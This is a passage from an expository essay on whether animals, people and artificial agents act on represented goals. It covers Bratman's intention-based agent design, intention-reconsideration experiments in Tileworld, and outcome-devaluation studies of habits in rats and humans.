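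Markers help explain how an animal could reliably stop at the right point without representing that point. In McFarland's terms, an action that ends when a marker appears may be merely goal-achieving, although Hill and colleagues call it goal-directed in their broader sense. The proposal leaves open how an animal weighs one need against another. A marker for water might start a rat drinking whenever it appeared, or it might only make drinking more likely, with hunger and danger also affecting what the rat does.

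Some of Hill and colleagues' other examples come closer to goals in the strict sense. A bird builds its nest before it has eggs to put in it, and a young songbird practises its song before it needs to attract a mate. The benefit comes too late to signal when to stop, so they argue that the bird has to evaluate its behaviour against a standard of correctness. If a songbird compares its singing with a memory of an adult's song and adjusts its voice to reduce the difference, a representation of the end state is guiding its behaviour.

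## What does commitment to a goal give an agent with limited time to think?

At every step, the reweigher at the pool compared going on with giving up, and the comparison took no time. A real animal or robot needs time to compare its options, and the world may change meanwhile. *Commitment* means keeping to a goal or plan without reconsidering it at every step. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that agents with limited time need commitment because it reduces how much they have to think about. On this view, the narrow focus that McFarland saw as the main fault of goal-directed agents is one of their advantages.

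### Intentions that limit deliberation

A year later, Bratman and two researchers in artificial intelligence turned his theory into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). They started from a weakness in two existing approaches. In decision theory, an agent calculates the expected value of each available course of action and chooses the best. The longer it calculates, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date when it finishes. Planning programs of the time usually worked out a plan for a fixed starting situation, as if nothing would change before the plan began. But if the farm robot spends ten minutes comparing routes to the pump, a tractor may be blocking the best one by the time it sets off.

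Bratman distinguished desires, which are each one consideration among many, from intentions, which commit the agent to doing something. Someone who intends to go to a meeting works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make them miss it, and plans the rest of the day around being there. They don't have to keep comparing the meeting with everything else they could do.

A plan saves thought in this way only if it is fairly stable, because an agent that kept reconsidering it would have to go through the alternatives each time. The plan should also be consistent with the agent's beliefs and other plans. It need not be complete. Nobody can foresee everything, so planning the distant future in detail is often a waste of effort. A person can decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay, as long as they settle those details in time to carry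 out the plan.

Some philosophers think an intention is only a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this hardly matters to a designer, because intentions serve a different function from other desires, whatever they consist of. In Bratman and colleagues' design, the agent stores its intentions explicitly and acts on them, so it is goal-directed in the strict sense.

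### The filter and the override

The design later became known as IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. One part of the agent proposes ways to fill in its unfinished plans, and another proposes options when it notices a change in its surroundings. A *compatibility filter* then compares each option with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates by weighing the compatible options against one another, and by default it ignores the rest.

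The default has exceptions. A *filter override* works alongside the filter and lists conditions that justify reopening a plan. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the intention it conflicts with. For example, if the farm robot intends to reach the pump by noon, it considers a stop at the tap on the way, which is compatible with that intention, but ignores an hour's patrol of the far field, which isn't. Retreating to the barn is also incompatible, but the robot will consider it when a tractor comes within 20 metres if the override lists that condition.

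Filtering helps only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the filter might check only whether two actions overlap in time or place. They accept that a filter that does so little computation will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged" and block some that do not.

The override will also make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display, carrying a new picture tube because worn-out tubes are a common cause. Bratman and colleagues call Rosie *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan and *bold* when it does not.

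| What Rosie finds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders | Turns it up and saves a tube, so caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders | Gains less than the deliberation costs, so caution does not pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders | Replaces it as planned, so caution does not pay |
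| A different spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Loses nothing, so boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare tube, easy to compare | Carries on | Misses a cheap improvement, so boldness does not pay |
| A slightly better spare tube, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Saves more time than the better tube is worth, so boldness pays |

No override can avoid all the bad results, because a more sensitive one wastes more time on deliberation and a less sensitive one misses more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change wouldn't need to deliberate, since it could accept every option that triggered the override. A designer can still choose a sensible balance. Rosie should usually reconsider when it finds a way to avoid using an expensive tube, but it should usually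 fit the tube it brought if the alternative is nearly the same. The agent might also adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after a lot of fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after missed opportunities.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

A simple calculation shows how often an agent should check its plan, depending on its surroundings. Suppose the agent checks every *n* steps, and each check reduces its payoff by *c*. At each step, the plan has a small probability *p* of becoming outdated because the world has changed, and each step on an outdated plan reduces the payoff by *L*.

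The checks cost *c*/*n* per step on average. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so the agent follows an outdated plan for about *n*/2 steps before it notices. Changes happen at a rate of *p* per step, and each loses about *Ln*/2. The total cost per step is therefore about

*c*/*n* + *pLn*/2

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so the best interval is *n* = √(2*c*/(*pL*)). With *c* = 2 and *L* = 4, the agent should check every 10 steps if *p* is 0.01 and every 5 steps if *p* is 0.04.

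| Steps between checks | Cost per step, *p* = 0.01 | Cost per step, *p* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

The figure of 1.70 is too high because a plan that is already outdated cannot become outdated again. Correcting for this lowers it to about 1.4.

With these numbers, an agent that reconsiders at every step does worst of all. But the result depends on *c*, how much the agent loses with each check. If *c* were 0.02 instead of 2, the best interval for *p* = 0.01 would be about one step, so constant reweighing would be the right design. McFarland's position is therefore strongest for agents that can compare their options quickly, or whose mistakes are very harmful.

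The agent also doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. The best interval between checks depends on the square root of *p*, so an agent whose estimate is four times too high or too low checks twice or half as often as it should. This raises its loss per step by only a quarter.

A timer is a crude way to decide when to check because it goes off regardless of what has happened. Suppose the agent instead has an alarm that responds immediately to any change that matters, and running it adds 0.05 per step to the agent's loss. With *p* = 0.01, the alarm triggers a full check once every 100 steps, which adds another 0.02 per step. The total is 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the best timer. False alarms on one step in 20 would raise it to 0.17, still well below the timer's total. This is the reasoning behind the filter override. The alarm's weakness is that someone has to know in advance which changes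 matter, and an agent whose alarm missed some of them would also need a timer.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers tested these ideas in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while obstacles block its way and the world changes unpredictably. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for controlling deliberation would depend largely on the environment.

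Their robot used the IRMA design. Its override compared only the points two holes offered and reopened the plan when a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin. The robot could then deliberate by dividing each hole's points by a measure of travel distance, which was the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it.

For example, suppose the margin is 3 points and the robot is heading for a hole worth 5 points, two squares away. The one tile it needs is one square from the hole. Then a hole worth 9 points appears six squares away, and its nearest tile is six squares from it. The difference of 4 points exceeds the margin and triggers the override. But the new hole scores only 9/(6 + 12) = 0.5, while the old one scores 5/(2 + 2) = 1.25, so the robot keeps to its plan. The quick test was wrong here, and the slower test is useful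 only if the quick one is sometimes wrong.

Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a timer. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, a bold agent kept its intention until it had carried it out, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani, who would rather call the bold agents "stubborn", reports that they did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation. When it changed very fast, the cautious agents did best. The formula for the best interval predicts the same pattern, since the interval gets shorter as *p* rises.

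Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) added an agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. The grid was 20 squares across, and an agent scored 10 points by reaching a hole. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 units of time, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 units. Schut and Wooldridge varied "dynamism", the speed at which the world changed relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and made each new plan take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps. An agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the highest possible score.

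The adaptive agent took the average distance from its position to all the squares on the grid and divided it by its estimate of how many holes had appeared since it last deliberated. If its intended hole was closer than the result, it carried on; otherwise it reconsidered. With an average distance of 12 and three new holes, for example, the result would be 4, so the agent would keep going towards a hole 3 steps away but reconsider one 7 steps away.

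When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than the other two at every level of dynamism. The bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and worse above that. When each plan took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance dropped most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one, but made far fewer moves.

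The bold agent's early lead cannot be due to planning time, because planning took no time. The interruption theorem implies that reconsideration does no harm if it takes no time and the agent values its options correctly, so the cautious agent probably valued its options incorrectly. It always chose the nearest hole, ignoring where the others were.

The adaptive agent also reconsidered *more* often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so it is better to replan sooner. The square-root formula predicts the opposite, since a higher *c* makes the best interval longer. The two probably differ because the agent's comparison leaves out the time that planning takes. Slow planning allows more holes to appear, which makes the agent more likely to reconsider. The result therefore doesn't show how often an agent ought to reconsider.

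The experiment still shows that an agent can do well by adjusting its commitment with a test that takes very little computation. But Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent accurate information about how often holes appeared, which an animal or robot would have to learn. Cariani also objects that the test is a poor estimate of the value of deliberation in general. It ignores how near the new holes are and, in versions of Tileworld where holes differ in value, how valuable they are. The average distance is also larger at the edges of the grid, so the agent sticks to its goal more there for no good reason.

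### Planning backwards from a goal

A goal can also make it easier to work out what to do. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) argues that reasoning backwards from a goal to an action takes less computation than predicting where every possible action would lead.

Suppose the farm robot's goal is a full tank. It looks for actions that would fill the tank and finds only one, pumping fuel. To do that it has to be at the pump, so it looks for a way to get there and finds the track through the yard. The track has a gate, so it looks for a way to open the gate. It never considers drinking, patrolling or hiding, because none of these would supply a missing condition. If an average of two actions could supply each condition, a ten-step plan would involve about 1,000 possible sequences. An agent that planned forwards from its current situation, with five possible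 activities at each step, would face nearly ten million.

The advantage of backward search is less clear in practice. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), backward search does usually have fewer possibilities to go through, because it considers only actions relevant to the goal. But backward search has to work with whole sets of possible situations, such as every situation in which the gate is open. This makes it hard to design good rules of thumb for guiding the search, and engineers choose forward search more often. Forward search can also benefit from a represented goal, because a planner can estimate the remaining distance to the goal and use that to decide which actions to try first.

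Backward planning also doesn't consider whether a plan is dangerous, so the robot's plan might take it right past a tractor. An agent could address this by working backwards to find a few possible plans and then weighing all their drawbacks, which would keep much of McFarland's trade-off but apply it to fewer options. An agent that already had an accurate value for every situation would not need to search in either direction. Backward planning is most useful when the agent has to find a new way of doing something.

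### Combining simple goals

Another advantage of goals, described in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, is that an agent can combine them. Someone with the goals of running a marathon and avoiding injury can form the goal of running a marathon without getting injured. They will still go on practice runs but lengthen them gradually. If they learn that regular stretching prevents injuries, they can add it to their training without learning a whole new routine.

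Combining behaviours directly does not work as well as combining goals. In the paper's example, a rat can have the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or the goal of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the small cheeses lie on opposite sides of the direct route to the big one. The best path for each goal bends towards its small cheese, so the average of the two paths leads straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first, it can look for a path that collects all three.

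This is a good argument against building complex behaviour by blending stored responses. It has less force against McFarland, because an agent that weighs costs and benefits doesn't average paths either. Such an agent can add the value of the blue cheese to the value of the pink one and look for the path with the highest total. Values, like goals, can therefore be combined, at least when the benefits add up. A goal such as "finish without injury" is harder to express as a sum, because finishing may be worth little to a runner who is badly hurt.

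### Stubborn goals in people

People often keep pursuing a goal after a better alternative appears. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review the evidence in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* and suggest that this might be useful because commitment saves thought, protects a decision from distraction, and provides motivation when the eventual benefit is too remote or abstract to guide each action.

One common explanation for such persistence is the *sunk-cost effect*, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. An experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022) suggests this cannot be the whole explanation. Adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned them afterwards tended to keep their first choice, although they had not yet put anything into it.

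A 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues examined which information people use while pursuing a goal. Participants progressed gradually towards a goal they had chosen, while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed independently, so switching was sometimes the better choice. As they progressed, they paid less and less attention to the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. The more committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. If the thirsty animal behaved like these participants, it would notice the predator on the way to the pool but might miss the berry bush.

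Holton and colleagues suggest that people monitor their current goal against a threshold, such as an expected rate of progress, without constantly re-evaluating everything else. This resembles the marginal value theorem's rule for leaving a patch, and it lets people override a commitment with little computation. In psychology's *Rubicon model*, a person compares possible goals, then stops comparing and pursues the chosen one. That makes it hard to explain how anyone ever gives up, a problem that monitoring against a threshold would solve.

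Other researchers doubt that the division is so sharp. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls it misleading to describe commitment as a single, one-way step towards a single goal. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* describes how thoughts of a rejected activity can disturb the chosen one, especially if the rejected activity was attractive. Commitment may therefore reduce the influence of other factors without removing it.

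Protection from distraction matters because people's preferences can change as a reward gets closer. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in hours. At noon, they compare a takeaway of size 4, available in five hours, with a home-made lasagne of size 9, ready in seven. They value the takeaway at 4/6, or 0.67, and the lasagne at 9/8, or 1.13, so they decide to cook. At five o'clock, as they pass the takeaway shop, they value the takeaway at 4 and the lasagne at only 9/3, or 3. If they reweigh the options then, they will buy the takeaway, but someone committed to cooking might hardly notice the shop.

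McFarland could answer that the problem is how the person values the meals. If each hour of delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion, their preference between the two meals would never reverse, and they could reconsider as often as they liked. But people's preferences do reverse in this way, and commitment may be easier to evolve or learn than a perfectly consistent way of valuing delayed rewards. Commitment helps whenever an agent judges better in advance than at the moment of temptation, and does harm when the later judgement is better.

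The argument about motivation differs in that the goal provides a new reason to act. Holton and colleagues cite the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once a game begins they mainly try to win. Trying to score gives a footballer something definite to do at each moment, which the value of friendship does not. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that people weigh costs and benefits carefully when they select a goal, but that once they have started, progress towards it matters most. They support this partly with everyday observations, such as how hard it is to stop playing solitaire. They also mention reports that people have died after playing video games for several days without a break, which is the danger McFarland saw in goals.

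The experiments provide stronger evidence that people are stubborn than that stubbornness is useful. In the laboratory, stubbornness usually lowers people's rewards, and the benefits that Holton and colleagues propose depend on conditions outside the laboratory, such as having many alternatives and little time. They list as open questions whether people adjust their commitment to suit their surroundings and how far other species share it. Some benefits may also arise only in social life. Bratman holds in *Rational Planning Agency* that plans help people organize their lives together, and Holton and colleagues give the example of a cook who can ask a housemate to buy the pasta only if the plan to make lasagne is unlikely to change.

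### Is thinking just another cost?

A defender of holistic control can accept that thinking takes time and include that time in the trade-off. The calculation of the best interval already does so, since it compares the loss from making a check with the expected loss from an outdated plan. An agent could make the same comparison as it goes along. Schut and Wooldridge's framework uses a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in which the agent always has a default action ready and deliberates only if the expected improvement is greater than the loss from delay. Suppose the default is worth 4, and thinking has a 30 per cent chance of finding something worth 9. The expected improvement is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the agent should think if the delay would lose it 1 and act immediately if the delay would lose it 2.

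But the agent needs those figures before it starts thinking, and estimating the chance of finding a better action also takes time, so it has to decide whether the estimate is worth making. If it always decides this by weighing the time required against the likely benefit, each decision requires another estimate, and the agent never gets to act.

Russell and Wefald simplify the problem by assuming that the agent considers one piece of deliberation at a time and acts immediately afterwards. This shortens the calculation but no longer guarantees the best choice. The agent also has to rely on the assumption without first working out whether it is worth using.

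Cariani proposes that a filter override should make an agent reconsider its plan when an incompatible option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. He rejects an override that depends on an alternative's overall desirability exceeding that of the current goal by some margin, because working out overall desirability is what deliberation is for. A person who has planned a trip to New York to see a musical may hear that a favourite artist is playing near home on the same day. They know immediately how much they like the artist, so they can reopen the question without first comparing the two options in full. This kind of test will sometimes waste time. The 9-point hole in Tileworld, for example, was good in one obvious respect but not worth pursuing.

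Bratman's own answer is that people mostly reconsider, or don't, out of habit. They do not deliberate about whether to deliberate, and what they do is rational if the habit is reasonable to have. This ends the regress because the agent can follow a habit without evaluating it, though someone outside can still evaluate the habit by its results. Bratman suggests that this two-level method, which selects habits by their consequences and then uses them to decide what to do, may suit the design of artificial planners better than a theory of human rationality.

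McFarland could accept much of this. He regarded natural selection as a designer, and his automaton model already relied on tuning rather than calculation. Selection could set an animal's habits of reconsideration over many generations, and it would not have to set them precisely, since an interval double or half the best length adds only a quarter to the cost. The regress is therefore no objection to a design that balances all the costs over an animal's lifetime. But it does rule out fully holistic control, because a factor that triggers no habit can't affect the animal's behaviour until it next reconsiders.

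The need for commitment alone does not show that an agent should represent goals, because positive feedback or a switching margin can also keep an animal at one activity without describing a state to reach. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that an agent should choose its actions by choosing plans, though a realistic agent cannot expect to find the best plan. A represented goal helps an agent choose plans because the agent can check whether other options are compatible with the goal and look for another means when the first one fails. A rat whose tendency to eat has built up will stay at its food, but that tendency contains no information that would help it find another route if a fallen branch blocked the usual one.

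## Do animals and people act on represented goals?

A represented goal is useful to an agent only if it affects what the agent does. The strongest case against goals is that they never affect what animals do. McFarland's 2008 book left this question open, but he seems to have been more doubtful in the Oxford seminars. Noble, recalling those seminars in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), remembered him as very sceptical that intentions matter at all. As Noble understood him, people's intentions are feelings that need not influence their behaviour. Psychologists had already devised a test of a similar idea in rats.

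### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat might press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Psychologists call the second a *stimulus-response habit*. Reward strengthens the link between the lever and the movement, but the link contains no information about what the reward was.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told these explanations apart by changing the value of the food after the rats had learned to press. This method, *outcome devaluation*, has three stages:

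1. *Training.* Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. *Devaluation.* Adams and Dickinson gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.
3. *Testing.* The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

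| Stage | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Earns food A, gets food B free | Earns food A, gets food B free |
| Devaluation | Develops an aversion to A | Develops an aversion to B |
| Testing without food | Presses less | Presses more |

Adams and Dickinson ran two experiments. In one, the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the other, the foods alternated within each session. The experimental group pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

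The final stage has to take place without food because rats in the experimental group would otherwise get an unpleasant food whenever they pressed, which could gradually weaken even a habit. The control group is needed because illness might make any rat less active. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

A stimulus-response habit cannot explain the difference. Both groups had earned the same food in the same way, so the link between lever and movement should have been equally strong in both. A later aversion to food A could not weaken that link, because the link contained no information about food A. A rat had never received a food it disliked after pressing the lever, so to press less it had to combine two facts it had learned separately: pressing produces food A, and food A is now unpleasant.

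Rats also respond more when an outcome becomes more valuable to them. In later experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses that produced differently flavoured drinks. Pairing a flavour with illness made the rats less likely to perform the responses that had produced it, and pairing a flavour with sugar made them more likely to, again in tests without any reward.

### Belief and desire in a rat

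In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for whether an animal's action is goal-directed. As *GOALIATH* restates them, the *belief criterion* requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the *desire criterion* requires evidence that it wants the outcome. In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues give a version that experimenters can test directly. The animal's behaviour must change as soon as the value of the outcome changes, even if the animal has never experienced the action leading to the changed outcome. Its behaviour must also change when the action stops causing the outcome.

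An action could pass the test of value without passing the test of cause. For example, a rat may approach a light that always comes on before food, and approach it less once the food has made it ill, even though approaching the light never produced any food. To test for knowledge of cause, an experimenter can deliver food just as often when the rat does nothing as when it presses a lever. A rat that pressed because pressing produced food then has no reason to continue.

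In *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) describe other evidence that rats know where their actions lead. Rats that have explored a maze with no food in it go straight to a food site on the first trial after they discover food there, while rats without that experience need several trials. Preliminary evidence also comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain with cells that respond to particular places. Before a rat chooses between two routes, cells for places along one route become active, then cells for places along the other, as if the rat were thinking through each option.

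Heyes and Dickinson's standard is stricter than McFarland's definition of a goal-directed system. A thermostat represents a temperature and acts on it, but it has no separate estimate of how desirable that temperature is, so experimenters could not devalue the temperature. Seed and colleagues discuss a lost honeybee that recognises a landmark, works out the direction and distance to its hive, and flies there by a new route. If the bee does this with an internal map, a represented destination guides it, but Seed and colleagues doubt it knows that its flying causes it to arrive.

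Experiments on rats also bear on how the represented food gets its value. On McFarland's account, the value of eating depends directly on the present food deficit, so a rat that is no longer hungry should press less straight away. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats don't always do this. He trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and tested them when they were not hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Similarly, rats that went from being full to being hungry pressed more only if they had already eaten the pellets when hungry. Psychologists call the process by which a rat learns how good a food is in each state *incentive learning*.

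Starlings can misjudge a reward for a similar reason. In an experiment that Seed and colleagues describe, starlings learned to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly fed. The blue key produced food after 15 seconds and the red key after 10. The birds later preferred the blue key, even though the timing of their pecks showed that they remembered both delays accurately. They apparently valued the blue key more because they had needed the food more when they learned about it.

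These results partly support McFarland. A rat may represent an outcome accurately but act on an out-of-date value, so that it responds less to its present hunger than it would under his moment-by-moment rule. But the fault is in how the animal updates the value, and storing values for actions instead of outcomes would not correct it. Seed and colleagues note that locusts and fish show the same bias as starlings, though in locusts it seems to come from a different mechanism, a change in the smell receptors. They suggest that valuing things this way probably benefits animals in most natural situations.

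### When an action becomes a habit

After long training, rats often fail the devaluation test and keep pressing a lever for a food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that the action has become a habit. According to Shea and colleagues, the habit system stores a value for each action based on how well that action has turned out, with only limited information about the type of reward. This makes choosing quick, but the stored value falls only after the animal has repeatedly experienced the disappointing result.

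In 1985, Dickinson argued that the length of training matters only because it affects whether a rat experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences this connection. Short training can have the same effect if pressing faster brings little extra food.

Experimenters can use different reward schedules to control whether a rat gets more food by pressing a lever faster. If every tenth press produces a pellet on average, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets about 1 pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 20 times gets about 2. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press releases it, both rats get about 1 pellet a minute. Rats are more likely to form a habit on the second schedule. Having a choice during training may also keep an action goal-directed. Klossek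 and colleagues found in 2011 that children who had chosen between two actions during training later avoided the one that led to a video clip they had grown tired of. Children who had practised each action separately, but just as often, chose both equally.

Recent experiments still find that mice are sensitive to the outcome of their actions after brief training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever to earn a flavoured drink. Before each test, they could drink freely for 45 minutes, either from that drink or from one with another flavour. Briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other, although they had drunk similar amounts of both.

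The evidence that a particular animal has formed a habit is often weaker. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, also from 2026, compared 20 ordinary mice with 15 mice of the BTBR strain after extended training on a schedule of the second kind. The BTBR mice pressed significantly less after devaluation (*p* = 0.032) and the ordinary mice did not (*p* = 0.17), which the paper interprets as a habit in the ordinary mice. But a *p* of 0.17 means only that the drop was too small or too variable to distinguish from chance. It does not show that devaluation had no effect on the ordinary mice, or that the two strains differed.

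Researchers have found it especially hard to produce habits in people through extra training. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for one day pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for three days kept pressing. Three later attempts to repeat this result failed.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the link between action and reward instead of the reward's value. Students pressed keys in response to shapes on a screen to earn points. They had 24 two-minute training blocks with one shape and 6 with another. During training, pressing within a given second had a 60 per cent chance of earning a reward, and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still had a 60 per cent chance, but not pressing had a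 90 per cent chance, so stopping was better. In the first experiment, the students' rate of pressing dropped from about 0.9 times a second to 0.38 for the heavily trained shape and 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra training.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that some apparent habits are really goal-directed actions. Someone who is full may still press for a snack because they want to take it home or think that a high score is the point of the experiment. The researchers therefore used money, and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Among 107 students, results were similar after one day of training and after three. Far fewer people seemed to act from habit than in the experiments with food, and the devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who did. Unplanned analyses suggested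 that some of these people had misunderstood the instructions.

The devaluation test is therefore better at detecting goal-directed action than habit. An animal that stops pressing because its reward has lost value must have some information about the reward, but one that continues may have a habit or may still want the reward. The recent results don't show that people lack habits. In other experiments, people made habitual responses when they had to respond very quickly, but the same people adjusted when they had more time. This fits the idea that habits are useful when there is no time to think.

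*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* challenges the division between will and habit, arguing that researchers still have no coherent theory of how the two supposed systems work or interact. If it is right, an action could be partly sensitive to its outcome without belonging to either system. That would weaken the division, but it would not explain away Adams and Dickinson's finding that information about a particular food changed what their rats did.

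### What this means for McFarland

The devaluation experiments refute the view that represented outcomes play no part in animal behaviour. *On representation, goals and cognition* requires a representation to have a user, and the rat's information about the food meets even this standard, because the rat uses it to decide whether to press. This is good evidence that some animals have represented goals, but it comes from only a few species, and others, such as the hunting spider *Portia*, may manage with rules of thumb.

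The experiments also make it harder to argue that such representations are unnecessary. An agent that stored only the value of each action would have to press the lever and get the bad food several times before it learned to stop. To do as well as the rats, it would have to store which food each action produces. McFarland could accept this but deny that the stored information is a goal, since an animal can predict an outcome without steering towards it.

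*Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) describes two ways in which a represented outcome can lead to action. The thought of the outcome may bring to mind an action that has produced it before, so that thinking of sugar makes a rat press the lever. Alternatively, the rat may consider pressing, recall that pressing produces sugar, and then evaluate the sugar. De Wit and Dickinson think this second route is particularly important for choosing actions that suit current needs. It is also close to McFarland's view, because a rat that evaluates the consequences of pressing could take danger and thirst into account.

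The experiments do not show whether represented goals are efficient. The rats faced no sign of a predator while they were pressing, so the results cannot show whether wanting the food shuts out other factors. An experimenter could test this by giving some of the rats an aversion to the food, then playing an owl's call to half of the averse rats and half of the others. The effect of the aversion would show whether the rats were acting on a representation of the food. If they were, and the owl's call also reduced pressing among rats that still liked the food, then representing the outcome would not have stopped them from responding to danger. Milinski and Heller's sticklebacks did respond to danger while feeding, but that experiment did not test whether they represented the food as an outcome.

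An animal that lacks a goal may not weigh its options either. Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues have evidence that starlings often choose between two sources of food without comparing them at the moment of choice. In their model, the bird starts to respond to each source as it would if that source were the only one, and it chooses the source it responds to first. The model predicts that recorded responses to a given source should be faster on average when there is a choice, because the bird will often have chosen the other source before a slow response can occur. If the bird compared the options first, one might expect it to take longer. This kind of choice can still favour the better food, because starlings respond faster to it.

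### Many criteria at once

The psychologist Bernhard Hommel's theory, *GOALIATH*, combines parts of both positions. It holds that people select actions by representing the actions' effects, but rarely for the sake of a single goal. Each action leaves a memory, an *event file*, that links the movement with the effects the person perceived. The person's present needs and aims act as selection criteria. Event files that match one or more criteria become active and compete, and the best match determines which action the person takes.

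The criteria come from many sources, including biological drives, acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and instructions just received. Suppose a woman working late at night is thirsty, wants to stay awake and does not want to wake her family. The scores below are invented to show the principle, since the theory gives no such formula.

| Possible action | Relieves thirst | Keeps her awake | Is quiet | Total |
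|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Grind beans for fresh coffee | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Make instant coffee | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose a woman is thirsty, wants to stay awake, and doesn't want to disturb her family with noise. She makes instant coffee, though it is not the best action for thirst or for staying awake. If her family were away, she would grind beans instead. Describing her goal as drinking instant coffee would leave out her reasons for choosing it.

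Hommel thinks that observers often make this mistake. He cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched a film of simple moving shapes and invented motives to explain the movements. He argues that scientists do something similar if they assume that an agent whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal must contain a matching goal. McFarland was similarly suspicious of explanations by purpose.

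But Hommel also believes experiments have found something inside the agent that does part of what a goal is supposed to do. People start an action faster when its expected effect is compatible with it, for example when pressing a key on the left will turn on a light on the left. The effect comes after the action, so it can influence the starting time only if the person anticipates it. Hommel concludes that the anticipated effect helps select the movement.

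If his theory is right, it counts against the premise that a goal shuts out other factors. Criteria that represent desired effects guide each action, but thirst, noise and tiredness can influence the same choice. This is much closer to holistic control than to the goal-holder at the pool. The theory also implies that people may fall short of McFarland's ideal of good design, because a compromise among criteria with different origins need not be coherent or rational. Its main weakness as evidence is that it shows how such a mechanism could work, but not yet that people's choices come from it. The experiments on expected effects support the part about anticipation more than the part about compromise.

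### Intentions in language and in the brain

For people, there is also an argument that does not rest on experiments. Montefiore claimed in the 1989 volume that nobody can make sense of language without concepts such as intention and goal. According to the publisher's summary of Montefiore and Noble, he concluded that these concepts must therefore be important for understanding human behaviour.

The philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning helps to show why someone might think so. Suppose a farmer shouts "Tractor!" to a friend standing on the track. On Grice's account, the farmer means something because he intends his friend to believe that a tractor is coming, and to believe it partly because she recognises that intention. If he had sneezed and she had looked round and seen the tractor, she would have formed the same belief, but the sneeze would not have meant anything. Some philosophers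 doubt that speakers form such elaborate intentions every time they speak, but Montefiore's claim depends only on an account of meaning having to mention intentions somewhere.

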